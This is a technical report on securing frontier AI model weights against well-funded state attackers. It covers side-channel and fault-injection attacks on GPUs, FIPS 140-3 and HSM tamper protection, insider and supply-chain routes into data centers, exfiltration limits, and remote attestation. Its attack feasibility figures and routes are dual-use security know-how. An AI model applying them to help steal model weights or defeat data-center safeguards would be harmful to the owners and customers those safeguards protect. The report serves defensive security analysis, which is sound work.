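Once the traces were ready, *BarraCUDA*'s analysis took about five minutes per 8-bit weight on one GPU. At that rate, a model with 300 billion weights would take 2.9 million GPU-years, or 29 years on 100,000 GPUs. If every weight needed only *Kraken*'s best figure of 10,000 traces instead of 300,000, and the analysis time fell in proportion, the same GPUs would need about one year. A state could afford that, so the number of weights alone does not rule out the attack.

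The other obstacles are larger. A Tensor Core adds several products before writing the result to a register, so the register depends on several weights at once. *BarraCUDA* and *Kraken* got around this by setting some inputs to zero. That does not work on a language model because the attacker can choose only the text, and the model converts each word or word fragment into a fixed list of numbers before the layer processes it.

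*Kraken* describes an alternative in which the attacker holds the other products constant and guesses their sum (32 bits) together with one weight (about 12 bits). That gives 2^44 combinations per weight, about 500 million times as many as *BarraCUDA* tested for a 16-bit weight. Because a language model's inputs are fixed lists, even holding the other products constant might require a laser to force errors in the chip during every run. Otherwise the attacker would have to measure the multiplications inside the Tensor Cores, and nobody has worked out how those leak.

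Noise is also a greater problem on a large GPU. Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues (2025) note in *ShadowScope* that even small devices can have a signal less than a thousandth as strong as the noise, and that a GPU mixes the activity of thousands of threads. The Jetson Orin Nano runs its threads on eight processor blocks, while an H100 has 132. *BarraCUDA* suggests placing several probes over a large GPU to record the blocks in parallel, but the probes would have to fit where the cooler sits. A large model is also split over several GPUs, and each leaks only its own part.

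The attacker also has to know the inputs, and confidential mode hides customers' prompts from the operator. An operator could buy access to the model and send its own prompts, but the server would normally process them together with other people's. Each later layer's inputs depend on the weights of the earlier layers, so the attacker would have to recover the layers in order, and errors would carry forward.

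Stealing a complete frontier model through its emissions is not feasible with published methods. *BarraCUDA* concludes that a well-funded company or state could extract a full network, but that network had millions of weights, not hundreds of billions. The risk is greater for companies that adapt an open model using low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the rest unchanged. An attacker who has the open model needs to steal only the extra weights.

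Smaller secrets are easier to steal than weights. *Kraken*'s antenna recordings clearly showed how many tokens (words or word fragments) the model generated. Earlier researchers had recovered the structure of networks from GPU emissions. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) studies attacks on output tokens and user prompts on small devices. A prompt contains far less information than a model, so scale is much less of an obstacle.

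An attacker could also target the encryption keys, which are smaller than the weights. The encryption hardware in an H100's copy engines uses the session keys that protect the weights on PCIe, and researchers have extracted keys from other chips' emissions for more than two decades. The operator could also run its own virtual machine on the GPU and request attestation reports repeatedly while measuring how the chip signs them. If firmware measurements and a fused secret fully determine the Attestation Key, that key stays the same until the firmware changes, so the operator could collect traces for months. Masking, which mixes random values into the calculation, can make such attacks much harder, but NVIDIA has not said whether its GPUs use it. When Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues reported the leak in the Jetson modules, NVIDIA acknowledged it and advised users to prevent physical access,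 which a customer renting someone else's servers cannot do.

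## How do hardware security modules resist physical attack under FIPS 140-3?

NVIDIA advised Jetson owners to keep attackers away from the hardware, while hardware security modules (HSMs) are designed to resist attackers who reach it. An HSM is a tamper-protected device that stores cryptographic keys and computes with them, so the keys never leave it in readable form. Banks use HSMs to check card PINs, and certificate authorities use them to sign the certificates that secure websites. The strongest models erase their keys when someone tries to open the device.

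FIPS 140-3 is the US standard for cryptographic modules, including HSMs. NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019) defines it and takes its technical requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790:2012. A module receives a rating from Level 1 to Level 4 in each of eleven areas, such as physical security, software, and operator authentication, and its overall level is the lowest of these ratings.

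The first version of the standard, published in 1994, was designed for settings ranging from a guarded facility to "a completely unprotected location". For a customer who distrusts the operator, a rented data center is effectively an unprotected location, even if it is guarded, because the guards work for the operator.

### What each level requires

AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024), a primer for companies that build products around one of its chips, summarizes the physical requirements. The table combines that summary with the standard's rules on zeroization, the immediate erasure of keys and other secrets.

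| Requirement | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Ordinary commercial parts and coating | Opaque | Strong or hard enclosure that resists probing through openings | As Level 3 |
| Tamper evidence | None | Seals or coatings that show damage | As Level 2, with individually numbered seals | As Level 3 |
| Tamper response | None | None | At removable covers and doors | Across the whole enclosure |
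| Zeroization | An operator may do it by following a procedure | The module does it on command | Also automatic when a cover opens | Also automatic when anything breaches the enclosure |
| Abnormal temperature and voltage | None | None | Built-in protection or laboratory testing | Built-in protection |
| Fault injection | None | None | None | Protection required |

Level 2 requires tamper evidence, which shows afterwards that someone opened the device. The evidence only helps if a person the owner trusts inspects the seals, and in a rented data center the inspector would normally work for the operator. It also comes too late to protect a secret the attacker has already copied.

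Tamper response starts at Level 3 and means that the device detects being opened and acts at once. Level 3 requires this only at covers and doors. The hard enclosure should make drilling through a wall likely to wreck the device, but no sensor has to detect the drilling. At Level 4, detection must surround the module completely.

The standard treats unusual temperatures and voltages separately from tampering. At Level 3, a vendor may choose either environmental failure protection, meaning features that guard the module when conditions leave its normal range, or environmental failure testing, in which a laboratory gains reasonable assurance that such conditions would not compromise the module (ISO/IEC, 2012). Level 4 requires the built-in features, because a laboratory can test only some of the conditions an attacker might create.

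Only Level 4 requires protection against fault injection, which the standard calls fault induction. Even a Level 3 certificate would therefore be weak evidence that a chip could withstand the $42 voltage attack that defeated AMD's Secure Processor.

### How a laboratory tests a module

The vendor hires an accredited private laboratory, which works through a published list of tests. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025) describes the rest of the process. If the laboratory finds a fault, the vendor corrects it and resubmits the module. The laboratory then sends a report to the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which NIST runs with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. Government reviewers question the laboratory about the report and issue a certificate, normally valid for five years. To shorten its queue, the program also grants two-year interim validations, for which it relies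 more on the laboratory and checks less itself.

The manual suggests tools for the physical tests, including utility knives, dentist's picks, a hammer, chisels, a rotary tool, a heat gun, spray coolant, an oscilloscope, a variable power supply and a temperature chamber. Testing laboratories choose their own tools, so some may use better ones. The list omits laser microscopes, X-ray machines and focused ion beams, some of which attackers can rent. A module that passes these tests has resisted a skilled person with workshop tools, but a state laboratory could use far more capable equipment.

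Physical side channels are the largest gap in the testing. NIST named requirements for "non-invasive" security, its term for resistance to such attacks, as the only major change from FIPS 140-2. Schaffer (2021) drafted NIST's rules for testing these requirements in *CMVP Approved Non-Invasive Attack Mitigation Test Metrics*, but NIST was still developing the rules in January 2025. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* (2025), a log of changes to the program's guidance, has no entry on non-invasive security through September 2025.

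ISO/IEC (2024) published suitable tests for Levels 3 and 4, which it describes as a "push-button" approach with moderate costs. These tests would catch obvious leaks, but an attacker who spent months on one device could find subtler ones. Until NIST adopts such tests, a FIPS 140-3 certificate does not show that a module resists the kind of measurement used to extract weights from NVIDIA's Jetson.

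### Inside a Level 4 device

IBM has sold Level 4 HSMs for more than 25 years. It introduced the 4758, a card that plugs into a server, in 1997. In November 1998, the card's hardware and basic software received the first Level 4 validation under the original FIPS 140-1. IBM also sold a version with weaker tamper detection, which received only Level 3. Several generations have followed the 4758, up to the current 4770.

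The card's processors, encryption hardware and memory sit in a sealed unit mounted on it. IBM's Sean Smith and Steve Weingart described the 4758's barrier in 1999. Layers of thin conducting lines surround the electronics on every side, and a circuit continuously monitors their electrical properties. A drill or blade would break a line or connect two of them. An attacker might try to expose the lines and bridge them with wire before cutting, so IBM made them hard to find and isolate by using a nonmetallic material that resembles the surrounding resin.

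Other sensors detect attacks that leave the mesh intact. Tech Monitor reported that the 4758 erases its secrets when it detects penetration, radiation, abnormal voltage, or excessive cold or heat. The cold and voltage sensors guard against cold boot attacks and fault injection. The radiation sensor guards against strong radiation, which can fix a pattern in memory cells so that erasure fails. According to IBM's *PCIe Cryptographic Coprocessor (FC EJ27 and FC EJ28; CCIN 4765)*, a later model permanently disables itself below about −38 °C or above about +90 °C.

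These limits would make freezing attacks much harder. DeepFreeze worked best at −30 °C, which the 4765 would tolerate, but researchers had to cool a root of trust to −196 °C to stop it without triggering its key erasure. The 4765 would erase its keys long before it got that cold. An attacker would have to chill the key memory through resin that conducts heat slowly, and do it faster than the sensor could react.

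The most important secret is a device key, certified by IBM and held in the card's battery-powered memory. The battery also keeps the monitoring circuit running while the card is unplugged, so the card is protected during shipping and storage. According to IBM, this protection is active from the time of manufacture. Removing the battery doesn't help an attacker, because it erases the memory and, according to the 4767 manual on ManualsLib, leaves the card "permanently inoperable".

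When someone drills into such a device, the response goes roughly as follows:

1. The drill changes the electrical properties of the mesh, and the battery-powered circuit detects it.
2. The circuit cuts power to the key memory and actively drains it, so the keys do not linger while the charge fades.
3. It resets the processors, which stops any work that is using secrets.
4. Data elsewhere in the device, encrypted under the lost keys, becomes unreadable.
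5. Without its device key, the card can no longer prove its identity or operate.

The device can respond quickly because it only has to destroy a small amount of data. The standard requires zeroization to be fast enough that an attacker can't recover the secret between detection and erasure. ISO/IEC (2015) lists shaped explosive charges among the attacks that designers of secure modules should consider, since a fast enough blast might cut the zeroization circuit off from the memory before the circuit can erase the secret.

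Erasing the device key when tampering is detected also makes attestation stronger evidence that the device is intact. According to the 4758's security policy, if a key certified for an untampered card signs something, then either that card holds the key or the application on it gave the key away. The card would have lost the key if it had detected tampering. An H100's attestation report doesn't provide this assurance, because its identity key stays in the fuses when someone opens the package.

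### What a certificate does not show

NIST states that conformance with FIPS 140-3 "is not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure". It wrote the requirements for sensitive but unclassified information, and gives hackers, political activists and economic competitors as examples of attackers. The design goal is to make an attack cost more than the attacker could gain. That works for a bank's keys, whose value is limited, but a state might put a very high value on the weights of a leading AI model.

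A FIPS 140-3 certificate also does not include an estimate of how hard the module would be to break. Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, comes closer to providing one. Its evaluators attack the product and rate each attack by adding points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment it requires.

For example, an attack that takes three months (10 points), needs experts in several fields (8) and uses custom-built equipment (7) scores 25 under the general method, provided that public information is enough and the attacker has unlimited access. That score is "beyond high", so a product can still earn the top rating for resistance if its lowest-scoring known attack scores 25. Smart cards use a separate scale.

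This is more informative than a FIPS level, but even the top rating doesn't rule out an attack that a small specialist team could finish in three months. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for a much stronger opponent, namely state operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. SL5 is RAND's term for security that could plausibly stop such operations. The draft sets FIPS 140-3 Level 3 as a minimum for the devices that encrypt links between sites, and combines two such devices from different suppliers rather than relying on one.

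### How HSMs have failed

Most published breaks of HSMs have exploited their software. In 2001, Michael Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge extracted keys from an IBM 4758 without touching the mesh. They used permitted commands to make it export keys under weak protection, then cracked that protection with a $995 circuit board. An insider with one particular permission would need about 20 minutes of access to carry out the attack. The flaw was in IBM's banking application, which was outside the Level 4 validation of the hardware and the basic software beneath it.

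In 2019, Jean-Baptiste Bédrune and Gabriel Campana of the cryptocurrency company Ledger took complete control of another maker's HSM by sending it malformed commands, without needing a password. They retrieved all its secrets, then used a flaw in its signature check to install firmware with a lasting backdoor. No enclosure could have prevented either attack, because the commands came through the ordinary interface.

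Physical attacks have also succeeded against certified devices. In 2024, Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab recovered a private key from a YubiKey, a small login token, by measuring its electromagnetic emissions for a few minutes. The flaw was in Infineon's cryptographic library, which had passed about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels over 14 years. Yubico's small hardware security module, the YubiHSM 2, used the same library. This is strong evidence that side-channel testing can miss a serious leak.

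A tamper mesh can also fail because it leaves a sensitive wire uncovered. In 2008, Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson used a paperclip to reach an unprotected data line through an opening in a payment terminal's case. The terminal had tamper-response circuits and had passed the card industry's security evaluation.

Nobody appears to have published a physical break of an IBM Level 4 coprocessor. This is some evidence that the cards are secure, since the product line is old and well known. But the cards are expensive, few academic groups have tried to break them, and an intelligence agency that succeeded would have strong reason to keep it secret. The lack of published breaks supports the claim that Level 4 defeats ordinary thieves and most laboratories, but it doesn't show whether a state could break one of these cards.

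### What lies inside the certified boundary

A certificate applies only to what lies inside the module's cryptographic boundary, which the vendor defines. The boundary can enclose a single cryptographic block within a larger chip, under the validation program's rules for "sub-chip" modules. Buyers can search NIST's public database by vendor and level, and each entry links to a security policy that describes the boundary.

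A FIPS certificate for an NVIDIA GPU's security processor or encryption engine would be useful evidence that the GPU generates keys and encrypts data correctly, but it would not cover weights in HBM unless the cryptographic boundary included the memory. Even a Level 2 validation of the whole package would require only opaque covers and visible damage after an attack. Level 4 would require tamper detection around everything inside the boundary, and NVIDIA does not appear to sell a GPU with such an enclosure.

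A product that a vendor describes as "in process" has even less standing. NIST publishes a voluntary list of modules that laboratories are testing, but warns that an entry on it does not guarantee validation. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* (2026) counted 233 modules on the list in June 2026.

NIST scheduled all remaining certificates under the older standard, FIPS 140-2, to move to a Historical list after September 21, 2026. Agencies may keep using those modules in existing systems, but according to Gervis's *What Happens on September 21, 2026?* (2025), vendors can no longer use the certificates to support new federal purchases.

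The change affects IBM's cards. NIST's *Certificate #4079*, for the 4769, had become historical before the deadline, and *Certificate #4558*, for a version of the 4770, had an end date of September 21. Both are Level 4 certificates under FIPS 140-2. A historical certificate does not mean that anyone has found a weakness, so the cards are physically as strong as before.

The older certificates also prove less than their level suggests, because FIPS 140-2 left fault injection and side channels to an optional category called "Mitigation of Other Attacks", which both certificates mark as not applicable. IBM says that the 4770 resists side-channel attacks. The 4770 also runs two pairs of processors in lockstep and compares them at every clock cycle, which should catch a fault that affects only one of a pair. These defenses may well work, but the FIPS 140-2 validation did not test them as protection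 against such attacks.

### How an HSM differs from an accelerator

An HSM is easy to seal partly because it is small and uses little power. The IBM 4769 draws at most about 23 watts, so it can shed its heat through a closed, resin-filled case. NVIDIA's Blackwell B200 draws up to 1,000 watts, more than 40 times as much, and sealing it the same way is a separate engineering problem.

An HSM can also have much less to erase than a GPU. Everything an HSM protects can depend on a single 32-byte key, which the device can erase by cutting power to a tiny memory. The model weights on one B200 can fill about 180 gigabytes. Even at its full memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second, the GPU would need about 22 milliseconds to overwrite them, and it would have to keep working during the attack.

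An HSM can also keep its key permanently inside one enclosure. When a model is split over many GPUs, the protected area has to include the links between them, or the GPUs have to encrypt all traffic on those links.

IBM's cards also need less maintenance than accelerators, requiring little beyond new batteries, which staff can replace without erasing the keys. Accelerators fail more often and cost too much to discard at the first fault. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it counted 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from HBM in 54 days. That is one interruption for every 11 years of GPU operation, or about four a day across the cluster. Staff need not replace the GPU each time, but if opening the enclosure destroyed the hardware, each physical repair would be expensive.

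| | IBM 4769 HSM | NVIDIA Blackwell B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum power | About 23 watts | 1,000 watts |
| Data rate | A few gigabytes per second at most, over PCIe | About 8 terabytes per second to HBM and 1.8 over NVLink |
| Size of the secret | Keys, which can all depend on one of 32 bytes | Up to about 180 gigabytes of weights |
| Interfaces | PCIe and USB | PCIe, NVLink and server management |
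| Cooling | The server's airflow, at 5 to 40 °C | Large heatsinks with forced air, or liquid |
| Number deployed | No public figure; one customer may need only a few | Millions of Blackwell GPUs |
| Running time without servicing | Years, limited mainly by the batteries | No public figure; Meta's H100s had one GPU or HBM interruption per 11 GPU-years |

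## Can a guarded data center make up for the gap against a state attacker?

Accelerators lack the tamper-detecting enclosure of an HSM, so the building and its staff have to keep attackers away from the hardware. A well-guarded data center can keep outsiders away and make theft difficult for a few bribed employees. But it does not protect a customer from the company that runs the building, and ordinary attestation does not show the customer whether the building is guarded.

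### The attacker's resources

Thiergart and colleagues took the attacker in their SL5 draft, with its 1,000 specialists and budget of up to $1 billion, from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. RAND reserves this category for the few operations that matter most to the most capable states. The category below it covers the standard operations of leading intelligence agencies, with about 100 people, a year of work and up to $10 million. RAND says the top states can run more than 100 of these a year. Even this smaller budget would pay for thousands of memory-bus interposers, or for 80 GPUs (about $3.2 million) to ruin while learning to open the package.

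RAND's experts also estimated how likely a single operation is to succeed with each method:

| Method | Standard state operation | Top-priority state operation |
|---|---|---|
| Compromising services or equipment the target uses | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Bribing or persuading an insider | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Placing an agent in a job | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Access approved by the organization's leaders | 40–60% | Over 80% |
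| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Armed break-in | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Penetrating physical hardware security | 20–40% | 40–60% |
| Military takeover | Up to 20% | 20–40% |

These odds apply to an average technology company with ordinary security, so they are probably too high for a guarded site. But when rating attacks on hardware security, the experts assumed the protection was in place and still gave a top-priority operation roughly even odds. "Success" means only that the method brings the attacker closer to the weights. The odds also reflect whether a state would be willing to act, which probably explains the low figures for a military takeover. RAND considers a takeover fairly easy for a state but expects it to provoke serious retaliation. The experts disagreed much more about physical and human methods than about hacking, so the figures are rough.

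### Routes to the hardware

A state can make recruiting a technician less risky by hiding its involvement. RAND (2024) explains that an agent can pose as someone who shares the employee's views, for example that AI companies should be more open. Some intruders don't need an employee's help, such as the attackers who posed as overnight janitors at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London and installed keystroke recorders on its computers.

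A state can also tamper with parts before they arrive or while they are away for repair. The CIA and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and through it had access to classified information from dozens of countries for decades. An altered GPU or server board reaches the data center before the weights do, so it has to work unattended and get what it collects out of the building.

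An attacker who gets discarded equipment has unlimited time to work on it. RAND notes that several companies threw out hard drives without properly destroying the data. A GPU's memory loses its contents without power, so a scrapped GPU would offer little beyond the identity key in its fuses. That key is still dangerous if the customer's list of approved machines includes the GPU.

The data center's operator has access to running machines, can use any equipment it wants and doesn't need to hide. A government can also pressure an honest operator. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points to national security letters, which are US government demands for records that forbid the recipient to disclose them. The government issued more than 11,000 in 2023. The post argues that an agency with such a letter would probably get everything through the provider's lawyers.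 This probably overstates what a letter can do, since a demand for records does not oblige a company to attach probes to a server. Other legal powers may go further, and the customer might never learn that anyone had used them.

Armed seizure has happened too. During Myanmar's 2021 coup, soldiers broke into data centers across the country and held resisting employees at gunpoint. At a Chicago data center, robbers overpowered a guard and stole servers in the site's fourth break-in in two years.

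The table matches each route to the attacks it would make possible, judging by what researchers have published.

| Route | Time with the hardware | Equipment | Attacks it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited technician | Minutes, on a machine in use | Whatever gets past the door | Memory-bus interposer, hidden recording device |
| Tampered part | Weeks or months, before the weights arrive | Full laboratory | Altered boards or packages, fault injection, extraction of identity keys |
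| Returned or scrapped board | Unlimited, after the weights are gone | Full laboratory | Extraction of identity keys, practice for other attacks |
| Hostile or compelled operator | Unlimited, before, during and after use | Anything that fits in the building | All of them, including months of side-channel recording |
| Seized site | Hours or days, on machines that may still be running | Portable equipment, then a laboratory | Interposers, cold boot attacks, reading keys from a frozen die |

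### Fifteen minutes or a month

Suppose a recruited technician gets fifteen minutes alone with a server that is running a model. The CPU's memory bus is the most realistic target, since the TEE.fail attack on it takes about fifteen minutes by one account. But the technician would have to shut down the server to insert the interposer, and the shutdown would wipe the weights from memory and should trigger an alert. The attack also requires control of the operating system's kernel, so the technician would probably need an accomplice.

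An attacker would be just as rushed with fault injection. Buhren and Krachenfels waited 13.5 to 46.5 minutes on average for a successful fault on AMD's older security processors. If opening the case and connecting the equipment took half of the fifteen minutes, the attacker would have about a 15 to 43% chance of success in the remaining time.

A technician who succeeded in a physical attack could leave with the attestation key of a machine on the customer's approved list. The attackers would still need the encrypted weights and a connection to the key broker. If the site keeps the weights and the broker on an isolated network, the stolen key is much less useful.

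Now suppose the technician can take the server away for a month, perhaps by claiming that it needs repair. The weights are lost when the power goes off, so nobody can read them in the laboratory, but the attacker has far more time to work on the chips. At Buhren and Krachenfels's rate of 1,100 attempts an hour, a month allows about 790,000 attempts. If a chip checks each signature twice and each check fails 0.2% of the time, the attacker has about a 96% chance of getting past both checks in at least one attempt. With a third check, the chance falls below 1%. A laboratory could also try to add taps inside the GPU's package, though this has not yet been demonstrated.

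The greatest danger comes when a removed server returns and the customer loads weights onto it again. The site can reduce this risk by taking any machine that leaves the room off the approved list and inspecting it as if it were new before relisting it. Guards and supervision matter most against a fifteen-minute visit, but an accurate inventory matters more against a month-long removal.

### The building in the SL5 draft

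Thiergart and colleagues base their physical requirements on ICD 705, the US directive for rooms where intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive material. Any system with network access to protected models must be inside a "Red Zone", whose walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier. Windows are forbidden unless safety codes require them. Everyone enters through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors that stops people from following an employee in. These measures mainly stop outsiders, such as the false janitors in London.

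Motion sensors and alarms are there to detect intruders who get through anyway. The required response time is 5 minutes if sensitive material is accessible in the room and 15 minutes if it is locked in approved containers. A running GPU with plaintext weights in its memory seems closer to the first case. An intruder who needs 15 minutes to use an interposer would have time to finish under the slower standard.

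The two-person rule guards against technicians recruited by a state. Only staff with the highest of five internal clearances may enter unescorted, and everyone else, including vendors' repair staff, needs a continuous escort. Two authorized people must be present at all times, so neither can spend fifteen minutes alone with a server unless the state has recruited both. If a site picks two of its fifty cleared employees at random each day, and a state has recruited three of the fifty, the chance that both are recruited is 1 in 408 on any given day. The chance that this happens at least once in a year is about 59%. The rule therefore depends on good vetting, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough without government help.

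The controls on electromagnetic signals include radio shielding and filtered power for the Red Zone and a ban on wireless devices. Racks that process protected models also need their own shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz, though the draft leaves open whether they need the full 100 decibels. A 100-decibel reduction leaves one hundred-thousandth of the signal's original strength. The number of recordings a side-channel attack needs grows with the inverse square of signal strength, so *Kraken*'s antenna test would need about ten billion times as many from outside such a rack, assuming the same background noise. This practically rules out eavesdropping from outside, but it does not stop a probe inside the rack.

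Inspection is the main defense against tampered parts. Sites examine critical hardware before its first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. They also test the security features on a sample of accelerators, for example by checking that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. Sampling is a weak defense against a state that needs only one altered GPU, since a site that tests 50 out of 1,000 would miss it 95% of the time. Physical inspection has to cover every part. Even then, X-rays could reveal a component added to a board but would be much less likely to reveal a small change in the die. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who alters a chip during manufacture can bypass every other protection.

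### Limiting what leaves the building

A tampered part is useless to a thief if it cannot send data out. The SL5 draft requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave the area where the weights are kept, so that copying a whole model would take impractically long, but it does not specify the exact limit. RAND (2024) suggests that Security Level 4 allow network connections to carry out no more than about 5% of the weights' size a year. For Security Level 5, it suggests that a fully isolated network release at most 50 gigabytes a month in total, with several people reviewing each release.

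The monthly limit of 50 gigabytes looks loose for a one-terabyte model. Copying all of it would take 20 months, but RAND advises designers to assume that a thief needs at most a tenth of a model's file size, because a compressed or partial copy may be enough. On that assumption, a thief could copy the model out in two months, so human reviewers would have to catch the theft. The 5% limit is much stronger and would lengthen the same theft to two years.

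Limiting output this tightly makes the model hard to sell as a service. Five percent of a terabyte a year is about 1,600 bytes per second, or roughly 400 tokens per second if a token takes four bytes. That might be enough for a company using a model for its own research, the main use Thiergart and colleagues have in mind, but a popular public service needs far more. RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such limits are worth the drawbacks.

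Caps on network traffic don't stop a person from carrying out a terabyte on a memory card the size of a fingernail, so RAND would ban unauthorized devices and search for them. A hidden radio or similar covert channel would also bypass the caps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* presents a design for a guarded building that combines cheap enclosures, sensors, jamming and unannounced inspections. The design tolerates a covert leak of a few thousand bits per second. Its parts would cost less than 1% as much as the computers, according to a preliminary estimate from a three-week study. If the defenses do limit leaks to 5,000 bits per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 50 years to leak. But a 256-bit key would leak in a twentieth of a second, so the encrypted weights must stay in the building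 too.

### What guards cannot cover

Guards and alarms cannot handle the seizure of a site, because soldiers can hold the building. A way to cut power to every rack at once would probably help most, since the weights in GPU memory fade without power. The attackers would then have to break the encryption on the stored copies or find the keys.

The SL5 draft also assumes an honest owner. Its requirements suit an AI company that guards its own models, and let the company's chief security officer certify the building. The draft lists as an open question whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. For a customer who rents servers, the certificate would come from the party they are trying to guard against.

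Few data centers are likely to meet RAND's Security Level 5 (SL5) soon. In 2024, RAND wrote that SL5 was not currently achievable. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposed purpose-built SL5 facilities for running finished models and said that companies could build them now with proven technology. This is compatible with the 2024 statement because the newer design accepts severe limits, including restricted physical access, little connectivity and fixed software. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The ordinary AI data centers that US companies are now building are not on track to be secure against advanced state threats, according to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*. The official guidance in NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) is still an initial draft with basic recommendations.

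### What a remote customer can verify

Ordinary attestation does not show whether a server is in a guarded data center. Google, for example, publishes the firmware of its confidential virtual machines so that customers can check it. According to the *Physical integrity* post, anyone can run that firmware on their own Intel server and get an attestation that looks exactly like one from Google's data center, because Google does not sign anything that ties the hardware to its buildings.

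Intel's proposed solution, Platform Ownership Endorsement, adds the operator's signature:

1. Each Intel server has a Platform Instance ID, which appears in its attestation quotes.
2. The operator signs a statement that it controls the server with that ID.
3. The customer checks that the quote and the statement contain the same ID and that the signature belongs to an operator it trusts.

An attacker's own server would fail this check. The scheme also helps after a key theft, but only if somebody notices it. A factory reset gives the server a new ID, the operator endorses that ID, and customers then reject quotes forged under the old one.

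Proof of Cloud, an alliance that includes several blockchain projects, verifies machines without depending on the operator's signature. At its first level, human witnesses check that a particular provider controls a particular machine. A planned second level would use data-center execution assurance, a method of proving that a TEE is running inside a provider's protected building. The method links the CPU's identity to a virtual Trusted Platform Module, a software version of the security chip in many computers, and aims to work even if the hypervisor is malicious. A third level would monitor machines continuously.

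The *Physical integrity* post is the main source for the status of these schemes. It is undated but appears to be from spring 2026, and its author works for a company that depends on TEEs.

| Proof | Who vouches for the machine | Status in the post |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro attestation | Amazon | In use, but without memory encryption |
| Azure confidential VMs | Microsoft | In use, but complex to verify |
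| Google Cloud confidential VMs | Nobody | Google reportedly working on a solution |
| Platform Ownership Endorsement | Any operator that signs | Specification published, tools not released |
| Proof of Cloud, first level | Human witnesses | Operating, but checks each CPU by hand and has no searchable public registry |
| Proof of Cloud, second and third levels | Security modules, then continuous monitoring | Not deployed |

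The post reports finding no equivalent of Intel's scheme for AMD's SEV-SNP. Intel's scheme covers only the CPU, so a customer would still have to trust the CPU to show that the GPU is in the same building.

These proofs would stop an attacker who extracts a key from a machine at home, the cheapest attack on confidential computing today, but they do much less against an attacker inside an approved building. A hostile operator could truthfully sign that it controls a server while an interposer sits on the server's memory bus. A witness's visit shows where a machine was that day but is little evidence of what someone attached to it a week later. A customer who relies on an endorsement is therefore trusting the operator again, which confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary.

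That trust may be reasonable for a commercial cloud company. The post quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google before moving to Apple, as saying the technology is for "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". Glaze also argues that a provider that ordered its staff to steal from customers would risk its whole business on one whistleblower. This is a good argument about a company's own incentives, but it is weaker when a government gives the order, especially one that can punish whistleblowers. A state that values the weights highly enough may not care about the company's business.

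Using several operators in different countries would not solve the problem. If they all run the same computation, one honest operator is enough to expose a wrong answer, but each operator that holds the weights gives a state another place to steal them from. A customer who cannot trust any operator needs protection that still works when the operator can attack the hardware in a laboratory.

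## What would have to change inside the accelerator?

Protecting secrets even from an owner who attacks the chip in a laboratory would require several changes, because the secrets are present in the HBM, the CPU's memory, the fuses and the computing circuits. The table lists the main proposals for redesigning the chips themselves rather than sealing them in a protective case.

| Redesign | Attack it answers | Furthest public stage |
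|---|---|---|
| Encrypted and authenticated HBM | Tapping the package, removing a chilled memory stack, forging page tables | Simulations for GPUs; weaker forms in server CPUs |
| Randomized CPU memory encryption | Interposers that match repeated ciphertexts | Sold in early SGX processors, then dropped |
| Attestation that does not depend on the CPU | A forged CPU quote with a relayed GPU report | Research prototype |
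| Memory isolation controlled by the accelerator | A compromised CVM that orders the GPU to release data | Research prototype |
| Glitch detectors and repeated checks | Faults during startup | On sale in HSMs and some small chips |
| Keys that the chip regenerates | Reading fuses under a microscope | On sale in some small chips |
| Sensors or a mesh over the die | Laser probing and ion-beam cutting | On sale in some small security chips |

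### Encrypting HBM

The GPU could encrypt data in its memory controllers, the circuits on the die that communicate with the HBM stacks. The key would stay on the die, and the GPU could generate a new one each time it starts. An attacker who tapped the silicon interposer, or who chilled a stack and removed it, would get only ciphertext. Erasure would become much faster, because instead of overwriting the weights, the GPU could make them all unreadable by erasing a 32-byte key, as an HSM does.

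The main difficulty in encrypting HBM is bandwidth. A Rubin GPU moves about 22 terabytes, or 1.375 trillion 16-byte AES blocks, to and from its HBM each second. A pipelined AES engine, which processes many blocks at different stages at once, can finish one block per clock cycle, or 1.5 billion per second at 1.5 gigahertz. The GPU would therefore need about 920 engines. A server CPU with twelve channels of DDR5-4800 memory moves about 460 gigabytes per second and would need about 19.

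In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) estimate that encrypting and authenticating all of an H100's HBM traffic would take about 11% of its power. They assume 75 simple operations per byte at 3 terabytes per second, and divide the total by the 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations the chip can do per second. A third of the operations are for authentication, so encryption alone would take less than 8%. This is an order-of-magnitude estimate, and dedicated circuits would probably use less power.

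AES engines also take up space on the die. *SeDA* (2025) explains that a single engine is too slow for an AI accelerator, while many engines working in parallel add a lot of hardware. It proposes a design with one engine. Any such design has to stretch each AES output over more data, so cryptographers would have to check that it is as strong as ordinary AES before anyone relied on it against a state attacker.

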